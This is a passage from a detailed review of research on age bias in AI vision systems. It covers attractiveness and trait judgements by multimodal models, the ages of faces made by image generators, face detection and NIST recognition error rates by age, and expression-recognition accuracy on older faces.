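The overall GRAS score has a similar weakness. It counts the traits, out of 100, for which a model's answers differ significantly between groups with at least one of five wordings, and averages the counts for gender, race, age and skin tone. The five models scored between 98 and 100. Malik and colleagues describe 0 as the unbiased ideal, but an unbiased model would score between about 5 and 23 on average, because each trait is tested with five wordings and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The exact figure depends on how closely the answers to the five wordings are related. With thousands of photographs, even tiny differences become statistically significant. The scores show that the models respond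 to these characteristics, but give little indication of how strongly.

The researchers had no information on people's facial expressions either. If the people in their fifties smiled less in their photographs, a model might have labelled them "unfriendly" for that reason. The test also leaves out everyone aged 70 or over, because the researchers wanted to avoid ethical concerns about testing bias with elderly people. The caution is understandable, but it means GRAS provides no evidence about the group for whom ageism may matter most.

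### From attractiveness to other judgements

An age preference in attractiveness scores could also affect other judgements. People tend to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues, such as intelligence, which psychologists call the "attractiveness halo effect". *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open multimodal models for the same effect.

The study used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothing, plus a copy of each photograph altered with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after filtering, and none less attractive. The models answered 91 either-or questions about each picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. The questions covered jobs, traits and other conditions. Because both pictures showed the same person, a consistent difference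 in the answers had to come from the filter.

The filter changed the models' answers in 86.2% of the scenarios on average. In 94.8% of the scenarios relevant to the halo effect, the models were more likely to attribute the positive trait to the more attractive faces. Gulati and colleagues also found age biases in a significant portion of the scenarios, and attractiveness influenced those biases too. Their test includes 54 people from the oldest group in FACES, all at least 69, and is one of the few to include real people of that age.

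Together with the attractiveness ratings, this suggests that models could disadvantage older people indirectly. A model might rate an older face as less attractive, and then rate the person as less intelligent or confident because of it. Each step has some support, but the two studies used different models and mostly different age ranges. A study would still have to test both steps together on the same faces.

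Selfie filters commonly smooth the skin, which makes an older person look younger as well as, by conventional standards, more attractive. Some of the preference for attractiveness that Gulati and colleagues measured may therefore be a preference for youth, particularly among the older faces. Comparing the filter's effect on people in their twenties with its effect on people in their seventies would help separate the two, especially if researchers also measured how many years younger the filter made each face look.

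### How old are the people in generated images?

Image generators must give every person they depict an age, even though they do not give scores. When a user asks only for "a person", the software determines that age.

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. They made 13,200 faces with each, using short prompts that specified race, sex and usually a quality such as "intelligent" or "unhappy", but never age. The newer version produced more realistic pictures but a narrower and younger range of both men and women. Flattering descriptions, such as "trustworthy" or "sociable", generally produced younger faces than unflattering ones.

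Like Stable Diffusion, other image generators produce too few older people. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) collected 56,000 faces from eight generators, four developed by Western groups and four by Chinese groups. They asked for a portrait of "a person", with no further description or with one of six emotions. In six of the eight generators, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces, leaving less than 20% for children, teenagers and everyone aged 40 or over.

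Prompts for sad, angry, fearful or disgusted people produced more men and more middle-aged faces than prompts without an emotion, and the faces scored lower for attractiveness. The researchers' software rated 46% of the "disgusted" faces as low in attractiveness, compared with 3.4% of the faces made without an emotion. The expression of disgust may explain part of that difference. The scoring software may also explain part of it, because at least one of the programs it combined was trained on CelebA. Classifiers trained on CelebA's tags respond to youth, so the scores may have fallen partly because the faces were older.

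In a larger study, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) examined 51,300 faces from 27 generators but reported no finding about age. They estimated how old each face looked only to adjust for age when comparing racial groups. Most of their prompts named an occupation, such as lawyer or cook, so the faces probably show mainly people of working age.

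Alvero and colleagues found that generated people are unusually good-looking. Human raters scored the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images above photographs of real people, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Youth could account for part of this gap if the generated people looked younger than the photographed ones. Alvero and colleagues could probably check this, because they have estimated ages for their generated faces.

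### How far can the age measurements be trusted?

These studies use software to estimate ages because the people pictured do not exist, and the software makes errors. Doh's and Wei's teams both used FairFace, a classifier that assigns each face to an age group. Wei and colleagues first tested it on photographs of real people. It chose the right group for 86% of the faces in the FACES dataset, but for only 73% on average across three datasets, two of which include children and teenagers. Most of its mistakes put people in a neighbouring group.

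They also tested the classifier on generated faces, by asking the generators for people of a stated age, such as "old", and checking whether the classifier agreed. It did comparatively well on people aged 60 and over. However, a generator asked for an "old" person may produce someone with white hair and deep wrinkles, who is easy to classify. The classifier could more easily mistake a healthy-looking 62-year-old in an ordinary picture for someone aged 40–59, so the studies may undercount people in their early sixties. That error cannot explain why 20- to 39-year-olds dominate, because it would not move older people into that group.

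The comparison between the two versions of Stable Diffusion is more vulnerable to error because version 3.5 makes more polished pictures. If smooth skin or flattering light lowers the classifier's age estimates, the change in style alone could make people seem younger. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic age classification could be biased, but they also looked through the pictures themselves and saw the same shift, which makes a pure measurement error less likely. Asking a few hundred people to guess the ages of faces from both versions would be a better check.

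### Older women and older men

Park and He's analysis of CelebA tags suggested that signs of ageing count against women more than men. The newer studies rarely test this directly. The attractiveness study estimated the effects of age and sex separately and did not report whether ratings fell faster with age for women. GRAS also reports results by age group and by sex, but not for the two combined, so readers cannot tell whether the models judged men in their fifties more harshly than women of the same age.

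In StylisticBias, adding red lipstick helped elderly women slightly less than young women, raising the share of favourable answers by 0.059 compared with 0.071. Adding a full beard helped elderly men more than young men, raising the share by 0.092 compared with 0.069. Each comparison has the advantage of keeping the person the same, but this evidence is limited because the differences are small and lipstick and beards are very different things.

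The contrast is clearer in image generators. In the images Doh and colleagues generated, flattering descriptions made women in particular look younger. "Unhappy" women in Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked older and less groomed than "happy" ones, and wore no makeup. In version 2.1, they had differed mainly in expression, with frowns and downturned mouths. The newer version therefore associates happiness in women with youth and grooming.

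Negative emotions went with older faces in both Doh and colleagues' study and Wei and colleagues', but in the latter they produced more middle-aged men. This difference comes from the prompts. Doh and colleagues specified the person's sex, so the generator could only make an unhappy woman look older. Wei and colleagues left the sex open, so the generator could also switch to a man.

### Is a model that shares human taste simply accurate?

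These attractiveness scores could be defended on the grounds that people, on average, rate younger faces as more attractive, and a model that predicts their ratings should reflect that. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Claude, Gemini and GPT ranked the faces much as the average of all the human raters did, with correlations of about 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. The typical human rater's correlation with the average of the others was 0.59. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the researchers averaged each model's answers over several rounds but had only one rating of each face from each person. Even so, a model that ignored age would probably have predicted these raters' opinions less well.

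The objection is sound if the question is what a particular group of people likes. But these raters were 26.7 years old on average, and 62% were women. Older people tend to prefer older faces, so a model that agrees with this group might describe the taste of 70-year-olds poorly. The models also gave much higher scores than the raters did (4.71 on average, against 3.02), so they matched even this group's taste only in how they ranked the faces.

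Using the score to make a decision raises a different problem. Suppose an employer has two equally qualified applicants, aged 25 and 45, and asks a model which one makes a better impression. If the model's scores fall with age as human ratings do, the older applicant starts 0.8 points behind. The model may be right that young raters would prefer the younger face, but that is no reason to think the younger applicant would do the job better. Making the model's predictions of those preferences more accurate would not help the older applicant.

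A model's age preference is a greater risk when its scores compare different people and affect decisions, such as whom to hire or whom a platform promotes. The same risk arises when a specialised classifier treats youth as a proxy for beauty. The preference hardly matters when someone asks a model to pick the best of ten photographs of themselves, because they are the same age in all of them, although the model may favour the one in which they look youngest.

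For character traits, the objection does not even show that the models are accurate. Unlike attractiveness, honesty and competence do not depend on what others think of a person's face, so a model that reproduces people's first impressions of an older face may be reproducing a shared mistake. Doh and colleagues note that limited evidence links good looks to traits such as trustworthiness or intelligence.

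A better objection is that the tests exaggerate the danger by forcing models to make judgements they would not otherwise make. Gulati and colleagues, who gave their models no neutral option, reply that these are general-purpose models and that users expect an answer. However, in pilot tests for the attractiveness study, some commercial models refused to rate faces until the researchers told them to respond only with a number. Even then, Claude refused 10 of 612 requests.

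A model that prefers younger faces may not act on that preference when it has other information. Alvero and colleagues ran a small pilot in which leading multimodal models assessed job applicants from written qualifications and a picture. The pictures were deliberately irrelevant, to test whether the models used them at all. The models could identify what the pictures showed but did not consistently take them into account. This is mildly reassuring, although a model might ignore an irrelevant picture and still be influenced by a face.

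Generated faces can influence people's judgements even when they don't ask a model for one. In their main experiment, Alvero and colleagues had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw several profiles with highly attractive AI-generated faces, others saw ordinary photographs instead, and everyone assessed the same 12 real candidates. Participants who had seen the generated faces recommended 72.5% of those candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group, and rated the candidates' trustworthiness 0.17 points lower out of 7. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

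The researchers chose the generated faces for their exceptional looks, so ordinary AI pictures might have a weaker effect. They did not examine whether older candidates lost more than younger ones. That would be worth testing, since the generated people in advertisements and on websites are likely to be young as well as attractive.

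## Are older faces harder for systems to detect and recognise?

Detectors miss older faces somewhat more often than younger ones in poor-quality photographs, and recognition systems mistake older people for one another more often than younger people. There is less evidence that recognition systems fail more often to match older people to their own photographs. Detection and recognition both have correct answers, so these are differences in error rates.

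### Finding faces in damaged photographs

The main evidence on detection dates from 2021 and 2022. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested the detectors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold as online services. They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets and made 75 damaged copies of each, with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, random noise and artificial snow, at five levels of severity. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in a copy than in the original.

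This method treats the result for the original photograph as correct. If a service missed an older man's face in both the original and the blurred copy, the study would record no error. The study therefore measures how damaging a photograph affects detection, not how often detectors miss older people in good photographs. Such misses are probably rare, since the researchers put the error rate on undamaged photographs at far below 1%. On the damaged copies, every service's average error rate was at least 7% on every dataset.

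| Dataset | Pictures | Where the ages came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Cropped faces from online photographs | People's guesses | 31% higher odds of error for the oldest group than the youngest |
| MIAP | Whole scenes, sometimes with several people | Annotators' impressions | Odds ratio of 1.383 between the oldest and youngest groups |
| Casual Conversations | Frames from videos of actors | The actors themselves | Errors 2.3% more likely per ten years of age |
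| UTKFace | Cropped faces | Software estimates that people checked | Errors 2.7% more likely per ten years of age |

The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct results, so 31% higher odds mean an error rate that is less than 31% higher. About 19% of the damaged Adience pictures produced errors. If the rate were 17% for the youngest group, it would be about 21% for the oldest. The youngest group in Adience is also an unusual one to compare against, because it consists of children under three.

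An increase of 2.3% per decade is smaller still, adding up to about 12% over 50 years. If damage caused errors in 9% of pictures of 25-year-olds, it would cause them in about 10% of pictures of 75-year-olds. Lighting mattered much more. The error rate in Casual Conversations was 7.8% for brightly lit people and 12.5% for dimly lit ones. However, the per-decade figure assumes a steady rise with age. When the researchers compared age groups directly, people aged 45 to 64 had 15% higher odds of error than people aged 19 to 45 in bright light, and 8% higher odds in dim light. Both gaps are larger than a steady 2.3% per decade would produce.

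### Free detectors had the same problem

Companies can also build products on detectors that academic researchers release for free. In *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three of these detectors on pictures from three of the datasets, damaged in the same ways as before. This time they compared the positions of the detected faces as well as their number, and compared the oldest people with younger adults or a middle age group instead of with small children. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that damage affected the detector's results less for pictures of the younger group.

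| Detector | Adience: 25–35 against 60+ | MIAP: middle against older | UTKFace: 19–45 against 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MogFace | 1.37 | 2.85 | 1.66 |
| TinaFace | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| YOLO5Face | 1.21 | 3.34 | 1.10 |

The age gaps on MIAP were large for two of the detectors. If MogFace handled 80% of the damaged pictures of middle-aged people correctly, an odds ratio of 2.85 would mean that it handled only about 58% of those of older people correctly. For TinaFace, the same calculation would give 78% for older people. However, TinaFace had a clear age gap on the other two datasets, and it was the least reliable of the three detectors overall.

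Google's service showed no bias against older people on MIAP, the only such case among the 18 combinations of detector and dataset. That result seems to depend on the method, because Dooley and colleagues' first study found significantly more errors on older people for every service and dataset. A third paper, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), combined all six detectors, scored them with a stricter measure of position, and found that detection was always worse for the oldest group than for the middle-aged one. There is therefore good evidence that detectors do worse on older faces, but the size of the gap varies greatly between detectors and datasets.

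The researchers did not test why the gap exists. They suggest that it was largest on MIAP because its pictures show whole scenes instead of cropped faces. If so, older people would be at a greater disadvantage in security footage than in identity photographs.

For three of the four datasets, the studies also measured apparent age rather than chronological age. Annotators may have labelled a healthy-looking 70-year-old as middle-aged and a tired 55-year-old as old. Random mistakes of this kind would mix the age groups and make the gap look smaller. But if annotators tended to guess higher ages for people in grainy or badly lit pictures, the "older" group would contain more difficult pictures, and the gap would look larger. Casual Conversations avoids this problem because the actors gave their own ages, and it still shows a modest gap.

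These are also old results. The researchers ran the commercial tests in May 2021, and the companies may have changed their detectors since.

### Who is harmed by each recognition error?

Once a detector has found a face, a recognition system can still make a false match (accepting two people as one) or a false non-match (rejecting two pictures of the same person). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for NIST, that the harm from these errors depends on what the system is for.

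When someone unlocks a phone or passes through a border gate, the system makes a one-to-one check, comparing the person with a single stored picture. A false non-match inconveniences the rightful user, who can usually try again. A false match lets in an impostor, which harms the system's owner and anyone whose account or identity the impostor uses. In some of these settings almost nobody tries to impersonate anyone, so only false non-matches matter in practice.

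In a one-to-many search, the system compares a person with everyone in a database. A false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation for someone who never claimed to be anyone else. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose surveillance system produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. A false non-match may benefit the person searched for, such as someone who applies for a visa under a second name after a refusal.

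In police investigations, the software often returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, however weak the resemblance. A search for someone who is not in the database then always produces wrong candidates, whatever the person's age. Whether one of them is mistaken for a match depends largely on how carefully a human examines them.

The two errors are easy to confuse. *Does face recognition accuracy vary with age?*, a help page from the software vendor SAFR, reproduces a NIST graph of false non-matches but says it shows that false matches are more common among younger people. Someone who relied on that explanation would worry about impostors being accepted, when the graph shows how often rightful users are rejected.

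### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False matches were more common among the elderly and children than among middle-aged adults, and most common among the oldest adults and youngest children. This pattern held across datasets, countries of birth and algorithms, although the size of the difference varied. NIST's *False match rates with matched demographics using application images* (2019), an annex to their report, shows that women aged 65 to 99 often had the highest false match rates.

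False non-matches, by contrast, were often more common among younger people, particularly in police mugshots. There were so many exceptions that the report rejects any universal statement about age and false non-matches. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, for example, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false non-matches, especially if they were older. False non-match rates usually differed less than threefold between groups, whereas false-match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

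Higher similarity scores for older faces could produce both patterns. A recognition system normally applies the same similarity threshold to everyone. If pictures of different older people tend to get higher scores, more pairs of strangers will pass the threshold. If two pictures of the same older person also get higher scores, fewer rightful users will be rejected. The system would then accept older people too easily, which is bad for security but convenient for them at a border gate. This would explain the mugshot results, though NIST did not test for causes. Its demographics page mentions having too few of a group's faces in the training data as one possible reason for such a shift in scores.

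Many academic studies could not have detected this pattern because, according to Grother and colleagues, they report false non-matches after adjusting the threshold for each group so that every group has the same rate of false matches. This hides the difference in false matches between groups, and hardly anyone uses a system that adjusts its threshold this way.

### Has the gap narrowed?

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, with tables from March 2025, continues these tests for one-to-one algorithms. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall false-match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. One column shows the false-match rate at age 65 and over divided by the rate at ages 20 to 35, averaged over both sexes and five regions. A ratio of 1 would mean no age gap.

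The ratio is specific to one algorithm. Grother and colleagues compared averaging such ratios across the industry to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An organisation usually buys one algorithm, so it needs that algorithm's ratio rather than an industry average.

A talk by Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives one algorithm's false-match rates for men and women from six countries. In all 12 combinations of sex and country, the rate was higher for people aged 65 and over than for people aged 20 to 35, by a factor of about 3 to 13 (about 6 on average). Most of the increase came after age 50. Grother does not say how old the algorithm is or whether it is among the best, so these figures show that a large gap can exist but not that it is typical.

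The same chart shows that, in the worst case, the algorithm falsely matched two different women aged 65 and over from the same country about once in 150 comparisons. It falsely matched women of that age with women aged 20 to 35 only about once in 17,000. The risk to older people therefore comes mainly from other older people of the same sex and background, who would have the best chance of using their passports. NIST's *Cross-age false match rates with application photos* (2019) contains similar charts for earlier algorithms.

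An overall false-match rate can also mislead because random strangers are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study of a leading commercial algorithm in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs. Apple gives a false-match rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for its phones. It warns of higher risks for twins, siblings and children under 13, but does not mention older people in the warning, which Grother quotes.

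Age can also combine with other differences. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a 2022 NIST report that compared two groups at the same threshold. Among Polish men aged 35 to 50, one in 25,000 comparisons of strangers gave a false match, while among Nigerian women aged 65 and over, about one in 35 did. The second rate is about 700 times the first, but the groups differ in sex and country as well as age, so the gap can't be attributed to age alone.

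The best algorithms have probably reduced the gap, but the evidence is indirect. In 2019, NIST could detect no differences in false matches between groups for a few one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. In 2022, Idemia announced that its newest one-to-one algorithm had near-identical false-match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Neither result is specific to age, and the second is a company's description of its own product. The results suggest that developers can make large gaps much smaller, but they don't show how far developers have done so for people over 65.

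NIST's other current tables are less useful to older people because they don't compare age groups. The table of one-to-one false non-matches compares only regions of birth. The tables for one-to-many searches compare sex and region of birth. NIST acknowledges in its guide to these tables that age has an effect, but leaves it out. The omission is unfortunate because false matches in searches can do the most harm.

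### What would a tenfold rate mean?

Suppose an algorithm has the overall false-match rate used by NIST, 0.00003, but the rate for one group, such as women over 65, is ten times as high. In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, a stranger from that group would have a 1 in 3,333 chance of passing as a particular woman, compared with 1 in 33,333 at the overall rate. Her phone would be less secure, but most strangers would still fail, and most people never meet an impostor who tries.

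If an algorithm compared a person's face one by one with the faces of a million people from the same group, the expected number of false matches would be 1,000,000 × 0.00003 = 30 at the overall rate and 300 at the tenfold rate. Both are far too many for a system that acts without human review.

An operator would therefore choose a stricter threshold. If it lowered the overall rate to 1 in 100 million, and the group's rate were still ten times as high, a search for someone not in the database would have about a 1% chance of producing a false match at the overall rate and a 9.5% chance for the group. A stricter threshold would also cause more false non-matches.

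| | Overall rate | Ten times the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stranger passes a single check | 1 in 33,333 | 1 in 3,333 |
| Expected false matches among a million people of the same group | 30 | 300 |
| Expected false matches if 100,000 of the million belong to the group | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of any false match among a million at the stricter threshold | 1% | 9.5% |

The third row excludes matches between groups, which are much rarer. It shows that the result also depends on who is in the database. A police database with few older people would give an innocent 75-year-old fewer chances of a false match, which could partly or wholly cancel out the higher false-match rate. A database of pensioners would increase those chances.

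NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) uses the same kind of multiplication and adds up the results for each group in the database. It treats the total as a probability only when each false-match rate is far below 1 divided by the number of people in that group. A rate of 0.00003 with a million people does not meet that condition, so 30 is an expected number of false matches, not a probability. Some search algorithms do not simply make a million separate comparisons, and their false matches hardly increase with the size of the database. For those algorithms, only a direct test would show the risk to older people.

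### An old photograph is different from an old person

A person's age is easily confused with the time between two photographs, because both involve ageing. A 40-year-old with a passport picture from 15 years ago may be more likely to suffer a false non-match than a 75-year-old with one from last year, since the system has to recognise a face that has changed. A new photograph would solve the 40-year-old's problem, but it would not make the 75-year-old any easier to distinguish from other people of that age.

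NIST separately measures the effect of long gaps between photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes using mugshots spanning 17 years to do this. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by 2023 NIST was ranking algorithms separately on border photographs taken at least 10 years apart and mugshots taken at least 12 years apart.

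Algorithms have become much better at matching photographs taken years apart. In his talk, Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and another from 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also placed a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms in the 2026 version of the test all found it using a photograph from 2021. These are only demonstrations with two men, neither very old. Grother still lists long-term ageing among the main remaining causes of error, along with very poor pictures, childhood and injury, but he does not list old age itself.

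The effects of old age and of the time between photographs are hard to separate because older people can have longer gaps between their photographs. A 25-year-old cannot have an adult photograph more than seven years old, but an 80-year-old can have one from 60 years ago. Sorting results by age may not help. In the graph that SAFR reproduces, NIST assigned each pair of photographs to an age group using the average of the person's two ages, so pictures taken at 60 and 80 would fall into the same group as pictures taken at 69 and 71. To find out whether old age itself makes people harder to recognise, researchers would have to compare 40-year-olds with 80-year-olds whose photographs were taken equally far apart and were of similar quality.

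## How well do systems read older people's expressions?

Expression-recognition software makes more errors on older faces than on younger ones. In the most detailed test so far, accuracy was 12 to 15 percentage points lower for people aged 69 to 80 than for those aged 19 to 31. Some models mistook older people's resting faces for sad or angry ones, while others missed fear, disgust and anger. People also find older faces somewhat harder to read, so the software is responsible for only part of the gap.

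### Four commercial systems

Kim, Bryant and colleagues published the first clear evidence of age bias in systems that read expressions in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021). They ran the FACES photographs through Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound, and took the emotion with the highest confidence as each system's answer. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, for whom none exceeded 68%. Differences between men and women did not explain the gap. They ran the tests in 2019 and 2020, so the results may not describe current products.

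Kim and colleagues compare the systems' 68% accuracy with that of human judges, which they report was at least 95% on these photographs. That human figure seems too high. Wang found that in the ratings published with FACES, people chose the intended expression for only 76% of older faces. The systems were still less accurate than people, but by a much smaller margin.

### Same accuracy gap, different mistakes

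Kim and colleagues could see only the commercial systems' outputs, not how the systems worked. Wang instead tested five open models and chose them to separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training photographs. Two designs, QCS and POSTER++, each came in two versions, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, a smaller collection of internet photographs, each labelled by about 40 annotators. The fifth model, NLA, was trained only on RAF-DB.

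All five models classified the same 2,052 photographs, 12 of each of the 171 people in FACES. The table gives the percentage each model classified correctly.

| Model and training photographs | Young (19–31) | Middle-aged (39–55) | Older (69–80) | Fall from young to older, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 92.0 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 89.2 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 11.7 |
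| QCS, RAF-DB | 77.7 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 74.3 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 61.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 | 14.7 |

Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, so the table doesn't show that any model has a smaller gap than the others.

Although the totals are similar, the mistakes are very different. The AffectNet models recognised more than 90% of young people's neutral faces but only about 31% of older people's. They labelled 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry, in roughly equal numbers. The RAF-DB models did only slightly worse on neutral faces as people got older (by 5 to 14 points) and lost most of their accuracy on disgust, fear and anger. Their confidence scores also became less reliable with age. Every model recognised happiness almost perfectly in all three age groups.

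Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three other networks on AffectNet and found the same trouble with neutral, sad and angry older faces, so the problem is not limited to QCS and POSTER++.

### How much of the gap lies in the faces?

If older people's expressions are harder for everyone to read, some of the gap would remain no matter how well developers trained their software. Wang checked for this difficulty in two ways, without using an expression-recognition model.

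A group of 154 people of different ages rated the expressions in the FACES photographs. Their accuracy fell 8.6 points, from 85% on young faces to 76% on older ones. Older raters had no advantage with older faces.

The second was a simple classifier that used only the shape of the face, not the skin. Wang located 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the mouth, and measured how far they had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. The classifier used these movements to distinguish five expressions. It was right for 87.1% of young people's expressions and 78.8% of older people's, even when trained on the same age group it was tested on. The movements in older people's posed expressions therefore seem to be less distinct.

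Wang suggests that this may be partly because older people differ more from one another in how they show anger, fear and happiness. The evidence is weak, because none of the three differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The 8.6-point and 8.3-point figures don't measure quite the same thing. The shape classifier used the neutral photographs as its starting point and never had to recognise one, so its results provide no evidence about resting faces, where the AffectNet models did worst.

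The next table compares people's gaps with the models' gaps for each expression, in percentage points. A minus sign means lower accuracy on older faces. Wang ignored the models' "surprise" score here because the human raters could not choose surprise.

| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
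| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Average | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

Wang concludes that most of the gap comes from the models. People and models mostly have trouble with different faces. Neutral faces account for about 86% of the AffectNet models' total loss. On the other five expressions, those models lost about 2 points on average, while people lost about 8. The averages alone would suggest that most of the gap does not come from the models, since people's 8.6-point loss is more than half of either model average, but subtracting one average from the other makes sense only if people and models have trouble with the same faces.

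The same pattern appears in individual photographs. Among the older neutral faces that at least 90% of raters identified correctly, the AffectNet models misclassified 56%. Among older faces showing anger, disgust or fear that people found equally easy, the RAF-DB models misclassified between 52% and 74%. Wang estimates that the difficulty people had with each photograph explains 29% of the age effect on neutral faces in the AffectNet models, and almost none of the effect on anger, disgust and fear in the RAF-DB models. Wang's conclusion is therefore right for the worst errors, but no single percentage describes how much of the whole age gap comes from the faces and how much from the software.

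The AffectNet models' slightly better result on older people's anger could reflect a tendency to label older faces as angry, since a model with that tendency will also correctly identify more of the older faces that really are angry.

### What happened when Wang retrained the final layer

Most of each network in these models turns a face into a long list of numbers, called features. For each expression, a final layer then weights the features and adds them up to produce a score. Wang kept the rest of each network fixed and trained only a new final layer, using FACES photographs of 36 people who were all young, all older, or half young and half older. Wang then tested the layer on people who were not in the training photographs, and repeated the process with 20 random divisions of the same people.

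This table shows accuracy on older faces, in percent.

| Model | As released | New layer, young faces | New layer, half and half | New layer, older faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 78.2 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 77.5 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 62.6 | 78.2 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 60.7 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 46.8 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

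Models with a new layer trained on young faces were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older people than on young ones. When the layer was trained on older faces instead, the gap was about 4 points or less.

This shows that the features contain enough information to distinguish older people's expressions. A final layer can only use what the features contain, so if a network produced the same numbers for a resting older face and a sad one, no choice of weights could tell them apart. The new layers could distinguish older people's expressions, including those of people who weren't in their training data.

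The results from the new layers do not show why the released models fail, because the new layers had two advantages over the original ones: they were trained on older faces and on the same kind of posed studio photograph as the test. Even training a new layer on young people alone raised accuracy on older faces by 9 to 28 points. For four of the five models, that was more than the further gain from using older faces instead of young ones. Some of the first gain arose because the new layers could choose from only six expressions and could no longer mislabel a face as "surprise", but much of it probably came from training on similar studio photographs.

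The original layers may therefore have been trained on too few pictures of older people, or the photographs in FACES may be too unlike the internet photographs used for training. Wang mentions both possibilities. Telling them apart would require retraining the final layers on RAF-DB and AffectNet pictures with controlled mixtures of ages, but Wang did not have access to those pictures.

The gap also narrowed partly because some models got worse at reading young people's expressions. With a layer trained on young faces, NLA read 94.2% of young people's expressions correctly. With a layer trained on older faces, it scored 83.2% on older people and at most about 4 points more on young people, so its score for the young fell by around 7 points or more. A layer trained half on young faces and half on older ones would make more sense in a building that people of all ages use, since it kept at least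 three-quarters of the improvement for older people. Wang recommends trying this kind of retraining because it takes few resources. Researchers have also tried several other fixes.

### Image quality, cropping, intensity and design

Wang also tested four other possible causes of the gap, and it survived all of them.

Image quality was one possible explanation, since the older people's photographs might, for example, have been darker or had less contrast. Before any adjustment for image quality, the odds of an error were 1.8 to 3.2 times as high for an older face as for a young one, depending on the model. After adjustment, they were 1.5 to 3.4 times as high. Wang left out a common measure of sharpness because it responds to fine detail, including wrinkles, and was 90% higher on older faces.

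The gap also stayed between 12 and 14 points whether the software cropped the photographs tightly or loosely. But the loosest crop lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 points, which is more than the age gap, and two of the models no longer recognised any happy faces.

Older people might also make fainter expressions. Wang estimated the strength of each expression by comparing it pixel by pixel with the same person's neutral photograph in areas such as the brows and mouth. To avoid counting changes in skin texture, Wang divided the result by the change in the forehead and jaw. Among expressions of similar strength, the models still misread older faces 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as young ones. The measure is imperfect because people also crease their foreheads when they raise their brows in fear, but the results give no sign that faint expressions are the main problem.

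The size and design of the model hardly affected the age gap. The three RAF-DB models range from 11.7 million to 82.9 million weights, but their gaps differed by at most about 1.5 points.

The choice of training photographs had a larger effect on accuracy, but not on the size of the gap. Models trained on AffectNet were 15 to 17 points more accurate on older people than the same designs trained on RAF-DB. That advantage may not carry over to a care home, because the test gives all six expressions equal weight, while a real face is at rest most of the time. The AffectNet models lose their accuracy on resting faces.

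### Wrinkles or muscles?

Psychologists disagree about why people find older faces harder to read. Some think that wrinkles and folds hide expressions or look like expressions themselves. Others think that ageing facial muscles produce less recognisable expressions.

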